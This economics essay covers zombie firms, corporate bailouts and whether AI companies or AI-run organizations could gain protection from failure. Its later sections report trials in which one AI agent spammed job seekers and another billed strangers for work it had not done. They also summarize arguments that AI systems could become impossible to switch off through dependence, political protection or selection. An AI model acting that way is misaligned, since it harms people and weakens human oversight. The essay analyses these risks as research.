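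Andler (2026), in *Zombie Firms and Productivity*, repeated the Japanese test on French tax data. Healthy firms' employment grew slightly more slowly in industries with more zombies, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance, even with about 2 million observations. The data do contain signs that zombies slow the shift of workers toward productive firms. Productive firms normally add workers faster than others in their industry. Compared with the regression's prediction for an industry with no zombies, this tendency was about 10% weaker where zombies employed 8% of workers, the French average, and about 23% weaker in mining and utilities, where they employed 19%.

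Industries with more zombies also had fewer young firms, as did the Italian markets with many politically connected firms. But the link between zombies and young firms disappeared when Andler controlled for both industry and year, so low entry may be a lasting feature of the industries where zombies are common rather than a result of them.

The typical French zombie firm is older and has more assets than the typical healthy firm. Zombies make up 3.7% of mature French-owned firms but employ 8% of those firms' workers. Small firms borrow less and go bankrupt more often, so fewer of them last long enough to become zombies. Patient lenders are therefore probably one reason large firms outlast small ones.

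*Zombie firms in emerging Asia* (Hofmann, Liu and Shim, 2026) examines how troubled banks lend, using data that link firms to their banks in ten economies, including China, India and Korea. When the share of bad loans at a firm's banks rose by one percentage point, debt fell by about 1.6% at firms that were never zombies and rose by about 7% at firms that always were. Weak banks seem to have protected zombies at the expense of healthier firms. Zombies also paid slightly lower interest, 5.4% on average against 6.0% for other firms, despite being riskier.

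The share of assets held by zombie firms in these economies rose from 6% in 2008 to 13% in 2021. Hofmann and colleagues link the rise to annual growth that was about 0.2 percentage points lower. But slow growth also turns firms into zombies, so I trust this country-level estimate less than the evidence on individual loans.

### The pandemic

Zombies' share of employment in France rose by about one percentage point after the support programs of 2020, which many economists had expected to create a wave of zombies. France provided about €250 billion in support for businesses, more than half as state-guaranteed loans. Zombies' share peaked at 9% in 2022 and was back at 8% a year later. Bankruptcies fell so far that being a zombie raised a firm's risk of failure much less than before, and this effect had not fully returned to normal by 2023.

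*Pandemic and post-pandemic zombie growth developments and potential factors* (Lalinsky, 2025) reports a similar pattern in several European countries. The number of firms that could not cover their interest payments jumped, but the share of zombies changed little. Under the three-year rule, a bad year or two does not make a firm a zombie.

In Canada, the share of zombie firms fell during the pandemic. *Firm Performance, Business Supports and Zombification over the Pandemic* (Amundsen, Lafrance-Cooke and Leung, 2025) attributes this to firms that closed before they could become zombies and to government support that kept other firms reasonably healthy. Zombies may still have lowered Canadian productivity before the pandemic. *Did the COVID-19 pandemic zombify the economy?* (Amundsen, Lafrance-Cooke and Leung, 2025) cites an estimate that productivity in 2019 would have been up to 5% higher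 if all zombies had closed. The actual gain would have depended on how quickly their workers found better jobs.

### Problems with counting zombies

Estimates of how common zombies are depend heavily on the definition. In 2002, zombies held 15% of Japanese companies' assets by Caballero and colleagues' main measure, 28% by their broadest measure, and 9% if a company had to qualify three years in a row. Many French multinationals looked like zombies only because they reported their profits in other countries. Correcting for this lowered the zombie share of their employment from 14% to 10%.

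The Japanese and the newer definitions can also classify the same firm in opposite ways. Suppose a firm earns €5 million a year before interest and owes €6 million in interest. The newer definition counts it as a zombie because its earnings don't cover its interest. If its bank cuts the interest to €4 million to keep it alive, the firm no longer counts as a zombie under that definition, even though it now receives the subsidy that the Japanese definition is meant to detect. A general fall in interest rates also reduces the number of firms that the newer definition counts as zombies. Andler estimates that at 2012 interest rates, the French zombie share would have been up to 7 percentage points higher during the pandemic.

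Many zombies also recover. About 19% of French zombies lose the label each year, which would be about 34% over two years. Only about 13% of those in 2018 went bankrupt within two years, so most of the firms that lost the label must have improved, at least briefly, or left in another way, such as a takeover. In emerging Asia, only about 5% lose the label each year, but a firm there needs three good years in a row to do so. So a bank that waits for a troubled customer to recover is not always wasting its money.

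### The rescue of General Motors and Chrysler

The best-known case for a rescue outside banking is the 2009 rescue of two US carmakers. Both had been losing customers for decades and were running out of cash as car sales collapsed. General Motors' share of the US market had fallen from 45% in 1980 to less than 20% by 2009.

The Treasury used TARP money to rescue the carmakers, as it had for the banks. *Resolution and Restructuring*, a Yale case study, describes a $4 billion loan to Chrysler on January 2, 2009, and notes that some observers doubted whether Congress had meant the program for carmakers. The Treasury put about $80 billion into the industry, including auto lenders, and got back all but about $9 billion. It lost about $11 billion on General Motors and a little over $1 billion on Chrysler, but made a profit on Ally, General Motors' former lending arm.

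The money came with harsh conditions. In March 2009, the Obama administration rejected the recovery plans of General Motors and Chrysler and forced out General Motors' chief executive. Both companies then went through bankruptcy. General Motors' shareholders lost everything, and its bondholders had to swap their bonds for a minority of the new company's shares. General Motors also closed factories and dropped Pontiac, Saturn and Hummer. The union accepted lower pay for new workers, and Chrysler had to form an alliance with the Italian carmaker Fiat.

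The businesses survived. General Motors was profitable and back on the stock market by the end of 2010. Chrysler became part of a larger company when Fiat bought the rest of it in 2014.

### Was the rescue worth its cost?

Whether rescuing a firm slows growth depends on what would have happened without the rescue. In late 2008, the Center for Automotive Research, a group with close ties to the industry, estimated that nearly 3 million Americans would lose their jobs within a year if all three Detroit carmakers stopped producing in the US. Only about 240,000 of them worked for the carmakers. The estimate describes the worst case, because Ford was not about to fail and other companies would have bought some of the factories. But Ford's chief executive supported aid for its rivals, partly because the collapse of shared suppliers could have stopped Ford's production too.

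Austan Goolsbee and Alan Krueger, who had worked on the rescue in the Obama administration, defended it in a 2015 retrospective. They argued that no private lender could have financed the two bankruptcies during a financial crisis, so the companies would probably have had to liquidate. *The Chrysler and General Motors bankruptcies*, a book chapter published by the Mercatus Center, argues that ordinary bankruptcy might well have saved both companies, perhaps with less intrusive government help.

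Ordinary bankruptcy without public money seems unlikely to have worked. General Motors needed about $33 billion to get through bankruptcy, while the largest private bankruptcy loan until then, to the chemical company LyondellBasell, was about $8 billion. Critics have a stronger case about how the government used its power. Chrysler's secured lenders, who would normally be repaid first, got $2 billion of the $6.9 billion they were owed. A health fund for retired union workers had no such priority but received 55% of the new company. The government could have lent the money and let the court decide more of who got what.

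In *Reluctant Heroes Austan Goolsbee and Alan Krueger*, Kling objects that the two economists count the visible gains and ignore the unseen costs. Those costs include the sales and workers that other carmakers would have gained. Goolsbee had reportedly opposed saving Chrysler for a similar reason, because many of its customers would have bought from General Motors or Ford. Zombie firms crowd out competitors in the same way.

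The $9 billion loss also leaves out a tax break. General Motors was allowed to set about $45 billion in past losses against future profits, though the usual rules on changes of ownership would have restricted this. At the 35% tax rate of the time, the break was worth up to $16 billion, which brings the total loss to as much as $25 billion. If the average laid-off worker would have produced $50,000 less before finding a similar job, the rescue had to prevent 180,000 layoffs to make up for $9 billion, or 500,000 to make up for $25 billion. With US unemployment on its way to 10%, even the higher number is plausible for General Motors and its suppliers together. The case for saving Chrysler as well is much weaker.

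### Did the rescue change later behavior?

A rescue can be worth its cost at the time and still encourage other companies to take risks. Congress approved $1.5 billion in loan guarantees for Chrysler in 1979, and the company paid the loans back early. That success may have made Chrysler's second rescue easier to imagine, although it came 30 years and several changes of ownership later.

Studies of bond prices disagree about how lenders reacted to the government's 2009 intervention in Chrysler. *The Role of Government in the Labor-Creditor Relationship* (Blaylock, Edwards and Stanfield, 2015) found that bonds in heavily unionized industries lost value around the time of the intervention, as if lenders feared being treated like Chrysler's lenders. *The Chrysler Effect* (Anginer and Warburton, 2014) found no such loss and concluded that investors saw the rescue as a sign that the government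 might save other large unionized companies too.

Shareholders and top managers had little reason to hope for a similar rescue, since they had lost their money or their jobs. General Motors does not seem to have relied on one. In 2018, while still profitable, it announced plans to stop production at several North American factories. Workers and suppliers came out of the rescue better than shareholders did, so if the rescue gave anyone a false sense of security, it is more likely to have been them.

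### Saving the factory or only the company

Suppose a parts factory earns $30 million a year before interest but owes $500 million at 8%, so its interest is $40 million. If this continues, it will count as a zombie by the usual test. Its machines would fetch $80 million as scrap, while a buyer might pay $300 million for the working factory. If the lenders accept $250 million in new debt in place of the $500 million, interest falls to $20 million, which the factory can pay. The rescue keeps the factory running, and the lenders bear the loss.

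A second factory loses $10 million a year before it pays any interest. Cancelling all its debt would not make it profitable, so a rescue that doesn't also change how the factory works would only keep the company in business. Cheap loans would keep both factories open without either having to change. The typical French zombie firm is closer to the second factory, with a loss before interest of almost 5% of sales.

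The rescue of General Motors cut the company's debts, replaced its leadership and closed some of its capacity, which made it more like a bankruptcy than like the Japanese loans. By contrast, the politically connected companies in the 35-country study came out of their bailouts with more debt and were still losing money two years later.

How much a liquidation wastes also depends on the industry. Another tenant can take over a failed restaurant's premises within months, but a closed car factory may never reopen, and its workers' skills may be of little use elsewhere. Andler therefore warns against treating every liquidation as healthy. French zombies are most common in mining, utilities and the manufacture of vehicles and other transport equipment, where closing a firm is likely to waste the most.

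Better bankruptcy rules can help with both kinds of factory. *Fear the walking dead*, an OECD working paper, found that lower barriers to closing or restructuring a firm made exit work better and helped the most productive zombies restructure. Rescuing banks can also help, but only if they get enough capital to admit their losses. Japan gave its banks too little in the late 1990s, and they kept lending to zombies. Caballero and colleagues argue that the gains from a normally working economy could have paid for very generous support for the workers the zombies would have laid off.

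## Are AI companies becoming too big to fail?

People still run the companies that make the leading AI models, but those companies may be gaining some of the protections that banks and carmakers have had. Since 2025, the US government has become a large shareholder in a chipmaker and has discussed owning part of OpenAI. Some members of Congress already oppose an AI bailout, although no AI company has openly asked for one.

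### The government's stake in Intel

In August 2025, the Trump administration agreed to take a 9.9% stake in the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion. Intel had lost almost $19 billion the year before and had fallen behind its Taiwanese rival TSMC in manufacturing. Intel did not seek this tie to the government. Two weeks before the deal, President Trump had called on Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over past investments in China. Quartz (2026) reports that Trump later said he had asked Tan for 10% of the company "for free" and regretted not asking for more.

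The $8.9 billion came from federal grants that the Biden administration had already awarded to Intel but not yet paid out. Intel's shareholders therefore gave up part of the company for money they had largely expected anyway, which looks more like a charge for a subsidy than a rescue. But the government now had a financial interest in Intel's success.

By May 2026, the stake was worth more than $50 billion, a paper gain of over $41 billion. Shares in other chipmakers also rose, so the gain is weak evidence of whether investors expected the government to protect Intel.

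Besides the Intel deal, the administration obtained a "golden share" in US Steel, which lets it veto some company decisions, and 15% of what Nvidia and AMD earn from selling certain AI chips in China, according to Fortune (2025). Senator Rand Paul, a Republican, suggested that the government's part-ownership of Intel was a step toward socialism.

### OpenAI and the "backstop"

On November 5, 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told a Wall Street Journal conference that the company hoped banks, private investors and perhaps the government would help pay for its data centers. A federal "backstop", or guarantee, would let it borrow more against its chips and at a lower interest rate. OpenAI then planned to spend about $1.4 trillion on computing over eight years. If it borrowed half of that and a guarantee lowered its interest rate by one percentage point, it would save $7 billion a year.

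That evening, Friar wrote on LinkedIn that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop and that the word had muddied her point. The next day, the White House's AI adviser, David Sacks, wrote that there would be no federal bailout for AI. He argued that the US had at least five companies building leading models and that others would replace any that failed. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centers, and that taxpayers should not rescue companies that make bad decisions.

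About a week earlier, however, OpenAI had asked the White House to extend a 35% tax credit for chip factories to AI data centers and servers. *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, Scherer's report for the anti-monopoly Open Markets Institute, uses law professor Cheryl Block's distinction between overt and covert bailouts. An overt bailout props up a failing company directly, for example with a loan guarantee. A covert one works through tax relief, exemptions from rules or protection from foreign competition, and voters are less likely to notice it. The tax credit would not be a bailout of OpenAI, since OpenAI was not failing and every builder of data centers could claim it, but it shows how much a government could help a company while keeping its promise never to bail it out.

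### The talks about public stakes

OpenAI first suggested a government stake to the White House in 2025 or earlier, according to press reports summarized in Deutscher's *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government* (2026). The idea became public in June 2026. Asked about stakes in AI companies, Trump pointed to Intel and said, "I should be a stockbroker," according to a transcript published by Senate Democrats (2026). He also talked about making the public a partner in the companies. *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (Tech Times, 2026) describes one proposal, a "Public Wealth Fund" to which OpenAI would donate shares. Trump said he had spoken to AI executives, but his remarks surprised some leading AI companies, according to *Trump blindsided some AI companies with government equity talk* (Washington Examiner, 2026).

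In July, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI executives had suggested the government take a 5% stake in the company, worth $42.6 billion at its latest valuation. The government might take 5% of other AI developers too, although this could require an act of Congress. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, had not discussed a stake with the White House, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026).

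Trump returned to the subject in an interview that TIME (2026) published on October 1. Stan (2026) reports in *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* that he ruled out nationalizing the AI labs. Asked why the government did not take shares in them as it had with Intel, he replied, "I might. Maybe I could do that."

### Sharing the gains or buying protection?

Supporters see a public stake as a way to share the profits of AI with people who may lose work to it. The idea appeals to politicians as different as Trump and Senator Bernie Sanders (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). At OpenAI's valuation, a 5% stake is worth about $125 per US resident. The government already takes 21% of companies' taxable profits, which would eventually be worth more than a 5% stake. But a company that is investing heavily may report little taxable profit for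 years while its shares rise, so a stake could pay the public sooner.

A stake could also make a rescue more likely, though not because of the money the government would recover. A government that owned 5% of a failing company would have little left to lose, because the shares would already be nearly worthless. If a rescue added $100 billion to the total value of the company's shares, the government's stake would gain only $5 billion. A 5% stake therefore makes little difference under the rule that a government rescues a firm when the damage from its failure exceeds the cost of saving it.

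The political effect may be larger. A president who has boasted about a profitable stake would not want to explain its loss. In the 35-country study of bailouts, governments were much more likely to rescue formerly state-owned companies, though those companies may have differed from the rest in other ways.

OpenAI's offer of shares worth $42.6 billion could be a good deal for its shareholders. Suppose they think the company has an 80% chance of surviving and that their shares will be worthless if it fails. Giving away 5% of the company pays off if it raises the chance of survival above 84.2%, because 95% of 84.2% is 80%. Friendlier regulation or more government contracts could also make up for the cost.

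A government that owns shares in some AI companies would also regulate their rivals. The day before the report of OpenAI's offer, the Commerce Department lifted the export controls it had imposed on Anthropic's Fable model. If the government had owned part of OpenAI but not of Anthropic, that decision could have lowered the value of its stake. Equal stakes in all the leading companies would remove this conflict, but would give the government a reason to protect them from newcomers. Holding the shares in an independent fund with no voting rights and no say in regulation would reduce both problems.

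### How much damage would a collapse do?

In *AI Isn't Too Big to Fail*, Senator Adam Schiff (2026) puts the past year's investment in AI at $1 trillion. According to Scherer, five companies (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) planned to spend $770 billion on data centers and related equipment in 2026. That is roughly 2.5% of US GDP, although some of the money goes to imported chips and buildings abroad. If the spending stopped suddenly, builders and equipment makers would lose work even if no AI company closed.

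More of the money for AI infrastructure is now borrowed. Scherer reports $125 billion in new debt for it in the first ten months of 2025, more than seven times as much as a year earlier. Much of this debt is private credit, meaning loans from investment funds rather than banks. These funds invest money from insurers and pension funds. Scherer cites a projection that private credit funds will lend another $800 billion for data centers over three years.

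Scherer also argues that AI companies earn very little compared with what they spend, but that part of the report is out of date because it relies on 2025 figures, such as OpenAI's $13 billion in revenue. By July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning revenue at a rate of $100 billion a year, by the writer Benjamin Todd's count. They could still fail if their costs grow faster than their revenue.

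The AI companies most likely to fail are probably not the ones whose failure would do the most damage. Alphabet and Microsoft earn large profits from other businesses, so they could survive heavy losses on AI. A company that only makes models or only rents out chips could go bankrupt, but the data centers would still exist, and a new owner could keep the models running.

Its lenders might do worse. Suppose a company buys $10 billion of chips, partly with a loan, and assumes in its accounts that they will last six years. After two years, the chips are worth $6.7 billion on paper and the company still owes $5 billion, so the lender looks safe. But if the chips last only three years, they are worth $3.3 billion, and the lender loses $1.7 billion if the company fails. Scherer says companies assume five to six years but replace chips after two or three. That gap may overstate the problem, since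 old chips can still do less demanding work.

A fall in share prices would reach more people. In a House resolution, Casar (2026), a Texas Democrat, notes that ten or fewer AI-related companies are worth more than $27 trillion, over 80% of US GDP. If their shares fell by a third, investors would lose $9 trillion. But shareholders can lose money without setting off a chain of defaults. The crash of internet stocks after 2000 wiped out about $5 trillion, and the recession that followed was mild, although employment did not recover until 2005. The government did not rescue the internet companies. Rescuing one AI company would not restore the others' share prices.

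### The case for public support

One argument for support is that other organizations depend on AI. Frazier warned in *We may face another 'too big to fail' scenario* (2024) that AI companies' products had become essential to large businesses and that national security planners were counting on them. Sacks's reply, that rivals would take over, is convincing if one company fails for its own reasons, but less so if several fail at once. AI companies share lenders and suppliers, and some invest in their own customers, who use the money to buy their products. These ties could spread the damage from one failure to the rest.

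Congress has not always accepted such arguments. According to Scherer, it refused to save the Penn Central railroad in 1970, even though President Nixon and the Federal Reserve supported a rescue. A year later, it approved $250 million in loan guarantees for Lockheed, which made military aircraft. Military uses of AI would help a failing AI company compare itself to Lockheed. But after Penn Central went bankrupt, Congress kept passenger trains running by creating Amtrak, a public railroad.

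Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) proposes that, if investors abandoned the two companies, the government should turn them into national laboratories under democratic control. This would keep the technology available and need not save the shareholders. It could cost a lot, though, if investors had left because the models cost more to run than customers would pay.

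Temporary loans during a panic are easier to defend. If lenders stopped lending to everyone, a sound AI company might be unable to replace a loan that came due, and closing it would be wasteful. But it is hard to tell such a company from one that can never repay. Scherer points out that in 2007 the Federal Reserve offered banks short-term credit as though they were only short of cash, when many did not have enough assets to cover their debts.

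Scherer rejects a bailout of the AI companies themselves. He argues that they are neither strategically important nor vital to the economy, and that their failure would not spread through the financial system as a bank's can. The last point is the strongest, because people do not keep their wages or savings at an AI company, but it is weaker for the insurers and pension funds that have lent to these companies. The claim that AI is not strategically important is hard to accept when governments restrict the export of chips and models.

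### Would a no-bailout promise hold?

Casar introduced his resolution with Representative Maxine Waters on October 29, 2026. It opposes emergency loans, guarantees and share purchases for insolvent AI companies, and for financial firms that get into trouble by lending to them. It would send the AI companies through ordinary bankruptcy and help workers and pension holders instead. *'Let Them Fail'* (Manríquez, 2026) reports that thirteen House Democrats backed the resolution days before their party won the House, and that Waters is likely to chair the committee that oversees finance.

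Schiff (2026) also argued against bailouts in a November 19 Wall Street Journal essay, "No AI company is too big to fail". He warned of a risk to the whole economy and called on Congress to make clear that taxpayers would not fund a bailout. He also plans to introduce a Senate resolution, according to Political Wire's *Adam Schiff Plans No-AI-Bailouts Resolution* (2026).

Such promises are hard to keep for the same reason that a bank finds it hard to abandon a half-finished project. Suppose an AI company has spent $100 billion on data centers and needs another $40 billion to complete them. The data centers would be worth $45 billion finished and $10 billion unfinished. Private lenders will not pay to finish them, because that would leave only $5 billion after the extra cost, compared with $10 billion from stopping. But if stopping would also do $20 billion of damage to workers and suppliers,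 the country would be $15 billion better off if the government paid. Lenders can work this out in advance, so the promise may not deter them from lending.

To show that the danger is real, Schiff and Casar warn that a collapse could cause a financial crisis, and Casar's resolution compares the possible damage to 2008. This creates another difficulty for them, because the worse the damage they predict, the harder it is to believe that a government would not intervene.

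Past refusals to bail out firms did not last long. The US government let the investment bank Lehman Brothers fail on September 15, 2008, but rescued the insurer AIG the next day. Congress later passed the Dodd-Frank Act, partly to end bailouts. In 2023 regulators still guaranteed the uninsured deposits at Silicon Valley Bank, which served many technology companies, as the research institute PERI notes.

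Neither resolution would bind the Federal Reserve or the Treasury, which can act without a new vote in Congress. In 2020, the Federal Reserve bought the bonds of a wide range of large companies. A similar program could help AI companies without being called an AI bailout. Casar's resolution also lapses when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so its supporters will have to introduce it again.

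Casar's plan to support workers directly could do more to make a refusal to bail out companies believable than the refusal itself, because a promise is easier to keep if keeping it does less harm. *The Won't Get Fooled Again Act*, a proposal from the think tank New Consensus, would automatically turn failed companies that the economy depends on into public utilities, paid for by charges on the industry. The government would then not have to choose between a bailout and a loss of service. The charges might be hard to collect, though, if the whole industry was in trouble.

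The interest rates that AI companies pay are a better guide than politicians' promises to whether lenders expect a bailout. In May 2025, CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, had to offer 9.25% on five-year bonds, while the US government was paying about 4%. Lenders who were sure of a rescue would not have demanded so much. But CoreWeave is smaller than the leading AI developers, and it sold these bonds before the Intel deal.

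### Lobbying and election money

AI companies have also begun to spend heavily on politics. OpenAI's spending on federal lobbying rose from $260,000 in 2023 to about $3 million in 2025, and Anthropic spent about the same that year. OpenAI's 2025 spending was roughly $2.30 for every $10,000 of revenue, compared with 86 cents at the average firm in Cowgill and colleagues' data. Meta spent more than $26 million, but it lobbies on many issues besides AI.

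Election spending is much larger. Leading the Future, a political group that opposes state-by-state regulation of AI, raised $125 million in 2025. Its funders include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. The industry is therefore funding opposing sides, and one company may be paying to stop a policy that another wants.

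Most of this spending is about regulation, and there is no evidence that it was meant to secure a bailout. But political connections made for other reasons can still help a company get one. In 2008, banks that had spent more on lobbying and campaign contributions were more likely to get rescue money, although they could not have known years earlier that they would need it.

Weak regulation could also make a rescue more likely. An essay published by the National Education Policy Center accuses the AI industry of trying to delay regulation until its products are too embedded to restrain. If the industry succeeded, the failure of an AI company would do more damage, and a government would have more reason to prevent it.

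## Could AI-run organizations secure survival the same way?

An organization run by AI could in principle seek the same protection as a bank, a carmaker or an Italian building firm. It might do so without anyone planning or wanting it, because protection will spread if protected organizations last longer and others imitate them.

### The argument in four premises

1. Organizations differ in how much they spend on protection rather than on better or cheaper products.
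2. Protection lengthens an organization's life.
3. Organizations copy the policies of others that survive and grow.
4. AI makes political influence cheaper.

Suppose a software company sells an AI manager to trucking firms. Some copies spend spare cash on better routes, while others spend it on bidding for public contracts and building good relations with local officials. After five years, the software company trains a new version on the records of the firms still in business. If the firms with political connections lasted longer, the new version will tend to seek such connections too, without being told to and perhaps without the software company noticing.

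The first premise is true of companies run by people, since most of them don't lobby and a few spend heavily. Some evidence, mostly from Italy, supports the second. AI could make the biggest difference to the third and fourth. A trucking firm can't easily copy a rival's lobbyist, who may have spent 20 years learning the job, but it could copy a rival's software exactly.

### Where the argument comes from

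In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) applies Darwin's theory to AI systems. Following the biologist Richard Lewontin, Hendrycks argues that natural selection needs only three conditions: individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others. AI systems can meet all three, because developers make many versions, build new ones from old ones, and keep those that people use.

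Hendrycks calls an AI system selfish if it spreads at the expense of others, whatever it intends. In one example, people switch off a system less often when it is so deeply built into daily operations that removing it would be a nuisance, so such systems become more common than those that are easy to switch off. Hendrycks also imagines AI systems tied into power grids, and governments that grant AI a right not to be deactivated. In these examples, protection comes from dependence and sympathy rather than from bailouts or campaign money. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) restates the argument and applies it to AI managers that lay off thousands of workers.

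Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021) tells stories in which companies that don't hand their management or engineering to software fall behind, while the automated ones increasingly trade with one another in a "production web". In one version, some countries loosen their rules to attract these companies and prosper, so stricter countries have to do the same or fall behind. When people later ask for a shutdown, governments can't carry one out without fighting the companies and everyone who depends on them, so the companies gain political protection without having to lobby for it. Goods are also so cheap that nobody can show the consumer harm an antitrust case would need. The stories show how this could happen but not how likely it is.

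*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives political influence a larger role. It argues that economies and governments have served people largely because they needed them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI takes over that work, companies could use their growing wealth to shape policy through lobbying, donations or corruption, and that policy could make them richer still. This resembles the circle of wealth and influence that Zingales described. The paper stresses that this could happen without any AI system planning to seize power. AI companies already have reason to resist some regulation to protect future profits.

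Kulveit and colleagues worry about people losing control, whereas the entrenchment argument is about weak organizations outliving better ones. A very efficient AI-run company that ignored what people wanted would concern them but would not be an example of entrenchment. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such accounts, points out that they assume AI keeps improving without interruption while people gradually lose power. That assumption is also a problem for the entrenchment argument, because AI itself might improve more slowly if protection replaced productive growth.

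### A model of selection

Let $g$ be the yearly growth of surviving firms and $h$ their hazard rate. The total size of a group of similar firms then changes by about $g - h$ a year. If E stands for entrenched firms and P for productive ones, the ratio of E's total size to P's grows each year by about

$$(g_E - h_E) - (g_P - h_P)$$

Suppose entrenched firms grow by 2% a year and 3% of them exit each year, while productive firms grow by 4% and 7% exit. The entrenched group's total business then shrinks by about 1% a year, and the productive group's by about 3%. If the groups start out equal, the entrenched firms will have twice as much business as the productive ones after about 35 years, even though each productive firm grows twice as fast while it survives.

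But by then the two groups together will have shrunk to little more than half their original size. In a real economy, new firms would replace the lost business, and the result depends on what kind of firms they are. At the start, when each group has half the business, the two together lose 2% of the total a year. If all the replacements are productive firms, the entrenched share falls by half a percentage point in the first year instead of rising by half a point. The table shows where the shares settle if new firms always replace the lost business and then behave like others of their kind.

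| Entrenched share of new business | Entrenched share of all business in the long run |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 25% |
| 25% | 50% |
| 50% | 75% |

Entrenched firms make up a larger share of all firms than of new ones because they last longer. They take over only if newcomers copy them or can't enter the market. So the link between political ties and low entry in Italian markets is more worrying than the connected firms' longer survival.

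Entrenched firms can also lose their patrons. If their exit rate jumps from 3% to 10% whenever the party that protects them is out of power, they shrink by 8% a year during those periods, five points faster than productive firms. One such year undoes two and a half years of gains on productive firms, so they fall behind productive firms over time if their party is out of power more than two years in seven. Firms that share a single patron are especially exposed, because an upheaval that closed half of them would undo 35 years of gains.

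Selection speeds up when businesses copy each other. If 1% of productive business switches to the entrenched policy each year, the gap between the two groups' growth rates rises at first from two percentage points to four. Organizations run by software could differ most from ordinary companies in how fast they copy, since ordinary companies change their habits slowly.

### What the Italian numbers imply

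The Italian survival estimates suggest how strong the effect might be. Firms that employed any politician had an 8% lower exit rate, and firms that employed a high-ranking one had a 24% lower rate. Suppose unconnected firms have a 7% chance of exit each year and all firms grow equally fast.

| Tie | Yearly exit rate | Years for the ratio to double |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.0% | |
| Any politician | 6.4% | 117 |
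| High-ranking politician | 5.3% | 41 |

Survival alone would therefore spread ordinary ties very slowly. Among firms with a 0.6% chance of exit, which is typical of larger Spanish businesses, doubling the ratio would take almost 1,400 years. Selection through exit needs many exits, so it is weakest among the large firms most likely to have protection. It could be faster among AI-run organizations if they start and exit quickly. If half of them exited each year, an 8% lower exit rate would double the ratio in about 16 years.

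Connected Italian firms also added workers faster than other firms, by 3 to 4 percentage points a year. That difference alone would double their employment relative to other firms in about 20 years. Their labor productivity grew more slowly, so political ties could spread mainly by making firms bigger, without the trade-off between growth and survival that the model assumes. But these are associations among firms run by people, and an AI-run company might benefit much less or much more from a connection to a town councilor.

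### Trials of AI-run businesses

An organization has to survive for a while before anyone can copy it, and so far AI systems are poor at running businesses alone. Andon Labs published results from the newest trial, *Make Me a Million-Bench*, on December 5, 2026. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece, according to *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026). Each business had a bank account, debit card, website and email. The rules banned unsolicited messages and required easy refunds.

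All 15 businesses lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with an average loss of $89 and no sales. Among the busier businesses, Santa Picked Up made four sales and lost $177, and Same Day Funeral Programs made two and lost $503. Few new businesses run by people would make a profit in 77 hours either, so the trial shows that these models can set up a business but gives little evidence of whether they could keep one going.

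Three other trials used real money.

| Business | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| An existing phone app, run by GPT-5.6 Sol | 24 hours | No new revenue, $447 lost |
| Businesses of seven models' own choosing | 72 hours | No revenue, nearly $3,200 lost |
| A café in Stockholm, run by Google's Gemini | About a month | $5,700 in sales, over $16,000 spent |

Bottleneck Labs' *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business* describes a trial in which an app's users rose from 61 to 66. The model made several useful changes to the code but spent most of the day looking for a way to reach customers. Cash fell by only about $100, so most of the loss was presumably the cost of running the model.

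Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes worse behavior. Each model had $300, a computer and instructions to make as much money as possible. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses from a website and sent them spam. After email providers blocked Qwen 3.8 for sending too many messages, it billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it had not done. Bottleneck Labs voided the invoices at once. This attempted fraud was not political, but it fits Baumol's point about enterprise, because the model turned to an unproductive way of taking money when honest selling failed.

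The café lasted longer, and some of its results bear on political protection. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the AI manager advertised for staff on LinkedIn, opened accounts with wholesalers and got permits for outdoor seating. It also ordered canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used and 3,000 rubber gloves, and on some days it failed to order bread. Much of the $16,000 was spent on setup, so the café may have lost less per month later.

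The café's AI manager was better at paperwork than at buying bread. This may be a coincidence, or it may be because language models, which learn mostly from text, are suited to tasks like permit applications. If AI managers remain better at dealing with officials than at running a kitchen, protection will be relatively easy for them to secure. The gap could also close as models improve at ordinary business.

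Simulated businesses allow longer tests, and newer models do better in them. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), GPT-5.5 went bankrupt in two of five runs. The newer GPT-5.6 Sol never did, and finished with about twice as much in assets on average. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, which simulates a year of running a vending machine, GPT-6 Astra ranked first with an average bank balance of $15,515, ahead of Claude Opus 5 with $11,182.

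Even so, the models fall well short of a capable person. *Business Arena* (2026) tested 15 models in a simulated marketplace. The models lost money in 51% of runs, and the best expert-designed strategy earned more than twice the best model's average. Only four models kept their starting capital in every trial. *KiranaBench* (2026) simulated a neighborhood shop in India for 30 days. A simple set of fixed rules earned about 103,000 rupees, while the best model averaged about 14,000. Two models did worse than a shop that nobody managed, because they kept buying goods they couldn't sell.

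Companies are nevertheless giving AI more to run. *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how Andon Labs went from one vending machine to stores and cafés within about a year. None of these trials tested whether an AI manager would seek political protection, so the evidence on that comes from studies of single tasks.

### Few jobs, so a weaker claim to rescue

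Governments often justify rescues by pointing to jobs, and an AI-run organization may have few. In the earlier rescue-rule example, the government saved only companies with more than 1,000 workers. Suppose AI let a company with 2,000 workers make the same products with 50. The damage from lost jobs would fall to $2.5 million, but a rescue would still cost $21.5 million, so the government would let the company fail.

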